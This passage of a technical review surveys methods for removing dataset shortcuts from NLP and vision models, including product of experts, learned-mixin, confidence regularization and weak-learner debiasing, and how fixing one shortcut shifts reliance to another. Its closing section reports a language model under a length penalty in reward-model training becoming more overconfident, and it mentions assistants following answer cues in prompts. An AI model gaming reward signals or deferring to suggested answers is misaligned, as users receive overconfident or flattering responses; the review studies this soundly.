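If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability $b_y$ of 0.90, the example gets a weight of $1-b_y$, so it counts a tenth as much as it would unweighted. Mahabadi and colleagues' version, debiased focal loss, raises this weight to a power, $(1-b_y)^\gamma$. With their default of $\gamma = 2$, the same example's weight is 0.01.

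Filtering deletes the examples that a shortcut can solve, which can remove a lot of data. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, built bias-only models for four question-answering shortcuts and found that 61.9% of SQuAD's training questions could be answered by at least one of the four.

Clark and colleagues demonstrated a different weakness of reweighting by starting each MNLI hypothesis with a token that usually ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly all the same. On test data with random tokens, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained with random tokens.

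Product of experts reached 77.3% on the same test. It multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the results to add up to 1, and computes the loss on the combined prediction:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}, \qquad L = -\log \hat p_y$$

Consider a pair with high word overlap, on which the bias-only model strongly favours entailment and the main model leans slightly towards it.

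| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Main model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.360 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the correct label is entailment, the loss is $-\log 0.923 = 0.08$, compared with 0.92 for the main model alone. If it is contradiction, the loss is $-\log 0.038 = 3.26$, compared with 1.20. The example therefore has almost no influence on training when the shortcut predicts the correct label, but a large influence when it doesn't.

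The sizes of the updates follow the same pattern. Training raises the main model's raw score for the correct label in proportion to $1 - \hat p_y$. When the correct label is entailment, this factor is 0.08, compared with 0.60 in ordinary training. When the correct label is contradiction, it is 0.96 instead of 0.70, and the factor that lowers the entailment score rises from 0.40 to 0.92. If the bias-only model gives each label a probability of one third, the product equals the main model's own prediction, and the update is the same as in ordinary training.

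In the simple case, this training teaches the main model to ignore the shortcut rather than do the opposite. Suppose 90% of high-overlap pairs are entailments, 5% are neutral and 5% are contradictions, and the bias-only model has learned those frequencies. If the main model sees only the overlap, its best output is a probability of one third for each label, because the product of the two models' predictions then matches the frequencies exactly. It can reduce the loss further only by finding something that separates the entailments from the rest.

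Clark and colleagues give the general argument. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut features and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the example. If the two are independent once the label is known, then Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

Training fits the product of the two models to the left side. The bias-only model gives $p(c \mid x^b)$, so the main model is left to learn $p(c \mid x^{-b})$. The factor $p(c)$ is constant when all labels are equally common, as they are in MNLI.

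### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption often fails, because other features of an example can reveal whether the shortcut is reliable there. Clark and colleagues tested this by planting two tokens in each example. The first, at the start of the hypothesis, gave the correct label 90% of the time in 80% of the examples and was random in the rest. The second, at the end of the hypothesis, showed which of these two groups the example belonged to.

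With product of experts, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model on the examples marked as random, which left it biased against the clue. Used alone on those examples, it gave the label named by the first token only 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it a third. An assistant that avoids A after reading "I think the answer is A" would be making the same mistake.

Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the influence of the bias-only model vary from example to example:

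$$\hat p_c \propto p_c\, b_c^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{w \cdot h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer, $w$ is a vector learned during training, and the formula keeps $g$ positive. When $g$ is 1, the method is the same as product of experts. In the example above, $g = 2$ would raise the combined probability of entailment from 0.92 to 0.995, and $g = 0$ would return it to the main model's 0.40. On the planted tokens, $g$ fell to zero for the examples with a random first token and averaged 1.9 for the others. The main model then gave the named label 34.5%, close to a third, and its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts.

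Learned-mixin can also fail completely. The main model can learn the shortcut while $g$ shrinks to almost zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss, $wH(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b))$, where $H$ is entropy and $w$ is now a single number that sets the term's strength. The term penalises a near-uniform bias component, which keeps that component in use. On SQuAD with distractor sentences, the average $g$ was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. F1 on those questions was 42.3% without the penalty, about the same as with ordinary training, and 51.8% with it, but F1 on ordinary questions dropped from 80.6% to 75.9%.

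Part of the gain depended on knowing how the test's distractors were written. The bias-only model scored each sentence of the passage by the distinctive words it shared with the question. The better version ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never repeat those from the question. Without that adjustment, F1 was 48.3%. Clark and colleagues also used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty, and the effect of this practice on the wider record is discussed later.

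### Confidence regularization

The methods described so far weaken the training signal from examples that a shortcut can solve, but those examples also contain useful information. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) examined a model trained with product of experts to reduce its reliance on word overlap, and traced most of its lost accuracy on MNLI to those examples. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy but also the original poor result on HANS.

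Their alternative, confidence regularization, uses every example but teaches the model to be less certain about some of them. They first train an ordinary BERT on the whole dataset as a teacher. Then they flatten the teacher's predictions, more strongly where the bias-only model does well, and train a fresh BERT to reproduce the flattened predictions. If the teacher gives label $c$ the probability $t_c$, the target is

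$$s_c = \frac{t_c^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_c s_c \log p_c$$

Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.90, the targets become 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27. The labels keep their order, but the fresh model learns that overlap doesn't justify much confidence. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.05, the targets are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, almost the same as the teacher's.

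This method raised BERT's score on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and kept its accuracy on MNLI at 84.3%. Training a fresh BERT on the teacher's unflattened predictions raised the HANS score to 64.4%, so about two-fifths of the gain came from copying a teacher and had nothing to do with the shortcut.

Confidence regularization also needs enough examples that the shortcut can't solve. Utama and colleagues tested it on detecting duplicate questions from Quora. Word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training pairs, so most of the training targets were nearly uniform. On a challenge set of high-overlap pairs, the method raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 9.8% to only 19.8%. Product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on the set's duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularization lowered it only to 91.0%.

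Like this method, consistency training uses a copy of the model to supply the targets, but those targets don't need flattening because the copy answers the clean prompt.

### Second models that find the shortcut themselves

All of these methods require a known shortcut. From 2020 several groups tried to remove that requirement. Their work is the most relevant to held-out cues, since a developer can't build a bias-only model for a cue that nobody has thought of. They all assume that a weak learner picks up shortcuts first. If so, a model with little data, few parameters or little training time will rely mostly on shortcuts, and it can serve as the bias-only model without anyone having to identify those shortcuts.

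Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limited the second model's training data so that it would capture the shortcut. They first tested the assumption that models learn shortcuts early, by adding a digit to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses. The digit matched the label in 60% to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on test pairs where the digit was right and close to 0% on pairs where it was wrong. It learned other ways of solving the task only later.

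For the real experiment, they trained a copy of BERT for three passes over just 2,000 MNLI pairs. They chose these settings because the model then got 60% to 70% of the remaining training pairs right and was over 90% confident on most of them. They didn't use HANS to choose anything. This shallow model then replaced the bias-only model in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization.

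They also found a way to reduce the loss of useful data. During training, they gradually flattened the shallow model's predictions by raising them to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8, so the main model learned more and more from easy examples. On the Quora task, they also tried lower final powers. When the power fell to 0, which makes the last steps equivalent to ordinary training, the main model returned to its original reliance on overlap. Removing a shortcut early in training evidently gives little protection if later training rewards it again.

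Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the weak learner by using TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. Trained on all of MNLI, it got 67% right. On HANS it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the others, so it relied almost entirely on word overlap. Sanh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 training pairs on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. It had answered "contradiction" on 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" on 51%, mostly with high overlap. They also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" tended to go with predictions of contradiction, a cue beyond the two they had set out to look for.

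This is good evidence that weak learners pick up the well-known shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they learn nothing else. Utama and colleagues split MNLI's development set by whether a hypothesis-only classifier got each pair right. Their shallow models scored 72% to 77% on the pairs it got right and 48% to 50% on those it got wrong. Even the lower scores are well above the one-third expected from guessing, so the shallow models had probably learned some of the real task, though other shortcuts could explain part of the accuracy above chance.

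Product of experts discourages the main model from learning anything the weak learner can do, including any real ability it has. Sanh and colleagues tried increasingly large weak learners, up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed pairs, and its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, below chance. The weak learner's very confident mistakes are also an imperfect guide because they include many examples that are mislabeled in the dataset.

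Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, ran into the same problem. When they trained a small model first, froze it and used it in a product of experts, the main model did badly and sometimes fell close to chance. So they trained both models at once. The combined prediction is the product of the small model, the large model and the overall frequency of each label, and the loss is

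$$L = L_{\text{combined}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{small}}$$

The extra loss term trains the small model to learn whatever it can, leaving the rest to the large model. To keep both models from learning the same clue, the method repeatedly fits a simple classifier to each model's outputs, so that each model predicts the label as well as possible by itself. If both have learned that a certain word means contradiction 90% of the time, multiplying their predicted probabilities counts the evidence twice and gives over 99%. That overconfidence raises the loss, so training tends to remove the clue from one model, and the extra term makes the clue more likely to stay in the small one.

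Clark and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee every dataset bias is simple, but they write that most known ones are, and they expect models to be less prone to learn complicated ones. The main model would still be vulnerable to any complicated shortcut it did learn, because the small model could not represent it.

*Just Train Twice* limits the training time. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a standard model briefly, collect the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong, and train a new model in which those examples count $\lambda$ times as much:

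$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

The MNLI evaluation divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation. A standard model did worst on neutral pairs with a negation, at 67.9% accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group to 72.6% but lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%. A method given the group of every training example reached 77.7% on the worst group and 81.4% on average.

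Neutral pairs with a negation made up 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The errors were therefore only a rough guide to this group, and about 98% of the examples that gained weight came from other groups. In an image task where the background is correlated with the type of bird, the errors were more informative, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% to 86.7%.

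But somebody still had to know the shortcut, because Liu and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels to choose the length of the first training run and the value of $\lambda$. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group in the bird task was only 62.5%, lower than the standard model's. Needing group labels only for the validation set takes less labeling than needing them for the training set, but it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

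The basic design has stayed in use. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) replaces the single bias-only model with several "bias experts". It freezes them, then uses product of experts to train the main model against their combined predictions.

### How much the scores improved

The table compares each method with ordinary training in the same study. "MNLI hard" is the part of MNLI that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The main model is BERT except on TriviaQA-CP, where it is a version of BiDAF.

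| Method | Second model | Challenge test | Score on it (%) | Ordinary test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Overlap features | HANS | 62.4 → 69.2 | 84.2 → 83.5 |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | HANS | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin | Overlap features | HANS | 62.4 → 64.0 | 84.2 → 84.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | Overlap features | HANS | 62.4 → 66.2 | 84.2 → 84.0 |
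| Confidence regularization | Overlap features | HANS | 61.1 → 69.1 | 84.3 → 84.3 |
| Product of experts | Hypothesis only | MNLI hard | 76.8 → 79.8 | 84.3 → 83.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | Hypothesis only | MNLI hard | 76.8 → 79.2 | 84.3 → 80.5 |
| Confidence regularization | Hypothesis only | MNLI hard | 76.8 → 78.3 | 84.3 → 84.6 |
| Product of experts | BERT, 2,000 pairs | HANS | 61.5 → 68.5 | 84.5 → 80.7 |
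| Confidence regularization | BERT, 2,000 pairs | HANS | 61.5 → 67.7 | 84.5 → 83.9 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | HANS | 62.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | MNLI hard | 77.0 → 76.5 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Mixed capacity | Bag-of-words model | HANS | 61.0 → 64.4 | 84.3 → 83.3 |
| Mixed capacity | Bag-of-words model | MNLI hard | 75.6 → 77.6 | 84.3 → 83.3 |
| Product of experts | Entity types | TriviaQA-CP | 41.2 → 44.4 | 59.3 → 60.0 |
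| Learned-mixin with penalty | Entity types | TriviaQA-CP | 41.2 → 47.8 | 59.3 → 57.7 |

Clark and colleagues made TriviaQA-CP from an existing set of trivia questions by removing all questions about places from the training data and testing on questions about places. A model trained on what remains learns that the answer is almost never a place. The bias-only model's only input is the type of name each word belongs to, such as a person or a location. In a second version that held out questions about people, learned-mixin with the penalty raised the score from 39.7% to 44.4%.

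Debiasing with weak learners worked almost as well on HANS as debiasing with bias-only models designed for it, even though the weak learners were not given word overlap as a feature. But with product of experts, weak learners lowered MNLI accuracy by three to four points, compared with about one for the overlap features. Sanh and colleagues recovered most of that accuracy by adding some of the ordinary training loss back in, which gave 67.9% on HANS and 83.3% on MNLI.

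All the HANS scores in the table average the results on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Clark and colleagues also report the two separately, and product of experts looks less effective when they do.

| HANS heuristic | Accuracy where it is wrong | Accuracy where it is right | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 49% → 81% | 96% → 54% | 73% → 68% |
| Subsequence | 8% → 63% | 100% → 69% | 54% → 66% |
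| Constituent | 22% → 69% | 99% → 71% | 61% → 70% |

On lexical overlap, the model answered "not entailed" more often but got no better at telling entailment from non-entailment. It did get better at this on the other two heuristics, although it also made many new mistakes on entailed pairs. Min and colleagues' swapped sentences had the opposite effect, clearly improving results on lexical overlap but hardly at all elsewhere. Confidence regularization follows the pattern in this table, raising lexical overlap only from 72.4% to 73.3% and the other two heuristics by 9 to 14 points.

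One reason for the difference may be that a swapped sentence shows the model that it should look at who did what to whom, while a bias-only model only indicates what to distrust. The scores also don't show whether the model has lost the shortcut internally. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found signs that debiasing can make the shortcut easier to extract from the model's internal representations, as a later section describes.

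### Testing against a different shortcut

Most of these studies tested a model only on the shortcut it was trained against. Mahabadi and colleagues also tested each debiased model on the other shortcut. These are their results for product of experts.

| Trained against | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5% | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis clues | 84.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Word overlap | 84.6% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
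| Both | 84.4% | 78.6% | 68.0% |

Training against the hypothesis clues didn't improve the HANS score. The score fell by 1.5 points, but that is within the ordinary variation between training runs, so it isn't good evidence of harm. Training against word overlap raised the hard score by 0.4 points, which is also close to the noise. Training against both shortcuts at once produced most of the benefit on each. Debiased focal loss gave the same pattern.

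Clark and colleagues (2020) report a similar result with a hypothesis-only model. Debiasing with it raised the score on MNLI hard from 75.6% to 79.8% but the HANS score only from 61.0% to 62.2%, and it reduced ordinary accuracy to 76.9%. These two experiments are the nearest equivalent in this literature to training an assistant on one type of cue and testing it on another, and neither showed much transfer. However, the two shortcuts are very different, since one depends on which words the hypothesis contains and the other on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Many cues in assistants' prompts at least share the feature of suggesting an answer.

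The weak-learner methods should do better here, since they don't target a single shortcut. The mixed-capacity model improved on both tests, by 3.4 points on HANS and 2.0 on MNLI hard. With TinyBERT and plain product of experts, only the HANS score improved, even though TinyBERT had clearly learned the negation clue. Adding back some of the ordinary loss brought the MNLI hard score to 77.6%, a gain of less than a point.

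In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues took models trained on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four other inference datasets. The model debiased against word overlap gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of them and lost about half a point on the other two. The model debiased with the shallow learner gained between 0.4 and 3.0 points on all four. The differences are small, but they favour the method that doesn't require identifying the shortcut in advance.

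Sanh and colleagues, who trained on SNLI with TinyBERT as the weak learner, got more mixed results. Product of experts raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 69.7% to 74.1% but lowered it on a diagnostic set of varied linguistic phenomena from 55.3% to 49.3%.

Wu and colleagues' work on question answering provides the clearest evidence for covering several shortcuts. They trained on a large set of real search queries and tested on six other datasets. Confidence regularization against lexical overlap alone reduced the share of exactly correct answers on the original data from 63.7% to 58.3% and raised the average on the other six by only 0.3 points. They then used all four of their bias-only models together. An example lost influence only if all four could solve it, and shortcuts that were very common in the dataset counted for less, so most examples kept their influence. This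 version gained 1.3 points on the original data and 2.4 on the others.

How the four bias-only models were combined also mattered. Debiased focal loss, which averages their predictions, gained only 0.4 points on the other datasets. When Wu and colleagues trained on news questions, where all four shortcuts could solve just 1% of the examples, their own method made almost no difference.

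## What happens to other shortcuts when one is removed

Training a model against one of two MNLI shortcuts did little to reduce its reliance on the other. Those experiments couldn't show which shortcuts the model relied on instead, because nobody has a full list of MNLI's shortcuts. To find out, researchers have built datasets with several planted shortcuts. In these datasets, removing one shortcut often makes a model rely more on another, especially when the real task is hard.

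One explanation for such a shift is substitution. The model still has to predict the labels in its training data, so when it stops using one shortcut, it relies on the next easiest feature. Errors then increase mainly where the remaining shortcut misleads, and accuracy holds up on examples that contain no shortcut. The other explanation is general damage. The debiasing method may, for example, waste most of the useful data, and a weaker model makes more mistakes of every kind. Damage also lowers accuracy on examples without shortcuts, and it can occur even when the data contains no other shortcut.

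### A targeted shortcut and a hidden one

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets and planted two shortcuts in each. One shortcut is a token that goes with a particular label, and the debiasing methods target it. The other is an overlap between the two inputs, which represents a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

Three of the tasks are in English. In the synonym task, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" at the end, while a pair of antonyms counts as non-entailment. The researchers planted the token shortcut by changing "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some non-entailed pairs. They planted the hidden shortcut by starting both sentences with "What we think" or "What we believe", using the same phrase in both for entailment and a different phrase in each for non-entailment.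 One of the other English tasks uses logical statements with "and" and "or", and the other uses pronouns that take common sense to resolve ("The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders").

The remaining three tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, which limits how much BERT's earlier training on text can help. The model has to decide which sequence has the larger first number, which has the larger sum of its first five numbers, or whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13.

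Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. Each method used the predictions of a bias-only model that relied on the token and favored no answer when the token was absent. After training with reweighting or product of experts, BERT's answers agreed with the token about half the time, as expected if the token had no influence. The table shows how often its answers agreed with the hidden shortcut, where 50% again means no influence. The last column gives accuracy on test examples with neither shortcut.

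| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy, ordinary → reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sum | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100% → 99.7% |
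| Pronouns | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reliance on the hidden shortcut increased in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved confidence regularization. BERT could not do the divisibility and pronoun tasks, and after reweighting or product of experts it followed the hidden shortcut on them almost every time. Both methods would have looked completely successful on a challenge set aimed at the token.

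General damage to the model can't explain the results for reweighting. Accuracy without shortcuts fell by less than three points on every task, and a model that was merely weaker would not follow the hidden shortcut more closely than before. Confidence regularization, however, probably did some general harm. On the first-number task, it lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 85.5%, while agreement with the hidden shortcut rose by only five points.

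The researchers then made versions of the datasets in which the token was the only planted shortcut. On the first-number task, debiasing now worked, with reweighting and product of experts both raising accuracy from 86.7% to about 95%. On divisibility and pronouns, accuracy stayed within three points of chance with every method. Debiasing had stopped BERT from using the shortcut, but BERT still couldn't do the task.

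These versions have no hidden shortcut to move to, so they give a cleaner test for damage. Product of experts lowered accuracy on sums from 85.3% to 69.8%, and reweighting lowered accuracy on logic from 99.9% to 90.0%. The same method can therefore cause substitution on one dataset and damage on another.

Mislabeled examples made the shift worse. As Ravichander and colleagues raised their share in the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden shortcut. The increase was largest for models trained after filtering out the examples that contained the token. DeBERTa, a newer model, behaved much like BERT on the three English tasks.

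The datasets are small and artificial, and the size of the shift probably doesn't carry over to ordinary inference data. Mahabadi and colleagues' MNLI results show little sign of any shift. BERT can largely do MNLI, which has many more features to learn from than a sentence template with two planted phrases.

### Several shortcuts in images

Computer vision has larger experiments of this kind. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, made Biased MNIST, a dataset in which a model has to recognise a handwritten digit somewhere in a three-by-three grid. Seven other features, including the digit's colour, its position and the shapes in the other cells, each take the value associated with that digit in 70% of training images. All seven are random in the test images.

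Shrestha and colleagues tested seven debiasing methods, five of which need a label for the shortcut on every training image. On Biased MNIST, a standard model got 42.0% of the test images right. When only one shortcut was labeled at a time, those five methods all did worse, with average scores between 27.2% and 40.6%. Three of them relied less on the labeled shortcut but still relied heavily on the unlabeled ones. The same three had beaten the standard model by seven or eight points on a simpler task, recognising blond hair in photos where hair colour is correlated with gender.

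That pattern could come from substitution, but another experiment suggests that the methods also damage the model. Shrestha and colleagues labeled more and more of the planted shortcuts, up to all seven. The model then had no unlabeled planted shortcut to switch to, yet all five methods still scored below the standard model. This is probably because several of them sort the training images into groups by digit and labeled features, then give rare groups more influence. Each added feature has ten possible values, so it multiplies the number of groups by ten. With seven features there are far more possible groups than images, so a few unusual images can dominate training.

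Shrestha and colleagues found a similar problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The standard model averaged 44.8% across questions with common and rare answers. Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, raised the average to 46.9% when the labels distinguished only common from rare answers. With 133,328 narrower groups, Group DRO scored 19.4%. It scored even lower, 10.8%, with a set of 115 groups, so the number of groups doesn't fully explain the drops. They ran each of these experiments only once, but such large drops are unlikely to be chance. Results also depended heavily on how they tuned the methods, as a later section describes.

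Learning from Failure scored highest on Biased MNIST, at 56.6%, and needs no shortcut labels. It trains a second model to exaggerate whatever is easy to learn, then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. But it scored 2.5 points below the standard model on the hair-colour task.

The shortcuts a model uses also depend on what it can detect. The network in the main Biased MNIST experiments made little use of the digit's position. Its accuracy was only 2 to 9 points higher when the position matched the digit than when it didn't. After the researchers added layers that supply coordinates, the gap grew to between 11 and 26 points. The same could happen with assistants if a more capable model detects cues that a weaker one missed.

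*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of substitution. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The model must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fireplug or a cow) each match the car's type 95% of the time.

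The table gives their results for Group DRO. Each drop is relative to accuracy on the ordinary mix of images, where both shortcuts usually give the right answer.

| Shortcut labeled in training | Ordinary accuracy | Drop when only the background misleads | Drop when only the object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
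| Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labeling one shortcut reduced reliance on it but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by the other. Li and colleagues found changes in the same direction with all four label-based methods they tried, and the drop for the unlabeled shortcut grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. General damage to the model is a poor explanation, because when Group DRO was given labels for the background, ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points while the drop for misleading objects grew by almost 16.

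Even so, when both shortcuts misled, a model trained against either one did better than the standard model, because only one shortcut still misled it strongly. Training with labels for both shortcuts reduced all three drops but lowered ordinary accuracy by six points. A method that balances the groups by discarding images lowered ordinary accuracy much more, to 71.1%. Only 0.25% of the images of each car type have both a misleading background and a misleading object, so making every group that small discards about 99% of the data. Substituting one shortcut for another can't explain a loss of accuracy like this.

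Methods that look for shortcuts without labels also shifted reliance between the two. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, a standard model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After a second pass, the two were roughly equal. The effect of Just Train Twice therefore depended on when its first model, whose errors gain weight in the second run, stopped training:

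| First model | Drop when only the background misleads | Drop when only the object misleads |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| One pass | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 |

Models can learn different shortcuts at different times, so a single weak learner may learn one of them and push the main model towards another. This is a problem for the idea that a weak learner will reveal the shortcuts because it learns them first.

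Li and colleagues largely avoided the shift to other shortcuts when they knew what kinds to expect. They altered the images' backgrounds and objects separately, trained one final layer on each kind of altered image, and trained a classifier to set each layer's weight. Accuracy on ordinary images was 96.7%. It fell by 2.1 or 2.7 points when one shortcut was misleading, depending on which one, and by 5.9 points when both were.

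Their evidence from natural photographs is weaker. They found that models trained on ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, associate a Chinese watermark with cardboard cartons. Adding the watermark to test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. They then trained a model on images with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture. The watermark raised this model's accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without the texture training. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The overall loss of accuracy from the watermark barely changed, rising from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

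### Planted features and social bias in language models

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey from late 2024, cites Li and colleagues' result and lists how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as a topic for future research. It adds that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. Later experiments on language models have covered only parts of the problem.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three Llama models on data with irrelevant features planted in it. In one dataset, the correct answers contained a date that the question didn't call for. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good responses, with DPO and KTO, in which it learns from judgements of good and bad responses. The planted feature appeared in either 10% or 90%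 of the training examples.

With the feature in 10% of examples, DPO and KTO scored 78% to 80% on maths problems, and supervised fine-tuning scored about 55%. On questions about documents, supervised fine-tuning scored 40% to 47%, and DPO and KTO scored about 31%. Gaps already this large at 10% mostly reflect how well each method suits the task. The change in score between 10% and 90% is a better guide to robustness, and it was often only a few points. The largest change came when nearly all the preferred answers to document questions were "no answer".

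| Method | Accuracy with 10% | Accuracy with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| KTO | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| DPO | 30.9% | 28.4% |

Consistency training on output tokens (BCT) also trains a model to reproduce target responses, so it could teach any accidental regularity in those responses along with the intended behavior. However, Shuieh and colleagues planted one feature at a time and removed none, so their results don't measure a shift from one shortcut to another.

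Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, did measure effects on features that a fix didn't target, but they studied social prejudice. They applied four techniques to ten language models, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession one at a time. They then tested every model on all four kinds of stereotype with StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped continuation of a sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that is unrelated.

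The main measure combines a coherence score $C$, the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, with a stereotype score $S$, the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite:

$$\text{combined score} = C \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100-S)}{50}$$

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted kind of stereotype in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other kinds. But the formula makes it hard to tell whether a model with a lower score has substituted one stereotype for another or has just become less coherent. For example, a model with coherence $C=90$ and stereotype preference $S=60$ scores 72. If its coherence falls to 80 and its stereotype preference stays the same, the score drops to 64.

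Damage was clearly part of the cause. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and even fixes aimed at stereotypes about professions lowered the combined score for professions by an average of 3.2 points. Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype score separately and found many cases in which it improved for the targeted category and worsened for others. Some of these may be real shifts, but religion has only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by more than a point.

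Social bias is only partly comparable to a shortcut. Both are associations that a model learns from data, and both may be entangled with other associations. But StereoSet measures which sentence a model prefers, and neither the stereotype nor its opposite is a correct answer. Three of the four techniques also involve no training. Two remove a direction from the model's internal activations, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. These models are not trained to fit labels after the stereotype is suppressed, so they have no pressure to learn the next easiest feature. The study is good evidence that narrow fixes can have side effects in language models, but it provides little evidence about whether models switch shortcuts.

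### Penalising long answers

A closer parallel is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant on the scores of a preference model, also called a reward model. Many developers try to remove these models' preference for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model while subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

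Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 4 or 8, responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. With $\lambda$ at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

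Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that a length penalty directly discourages expressions of doubt and intermediate reasoning because both take up tokens, even if the reward model doesn't score confident answers higher.

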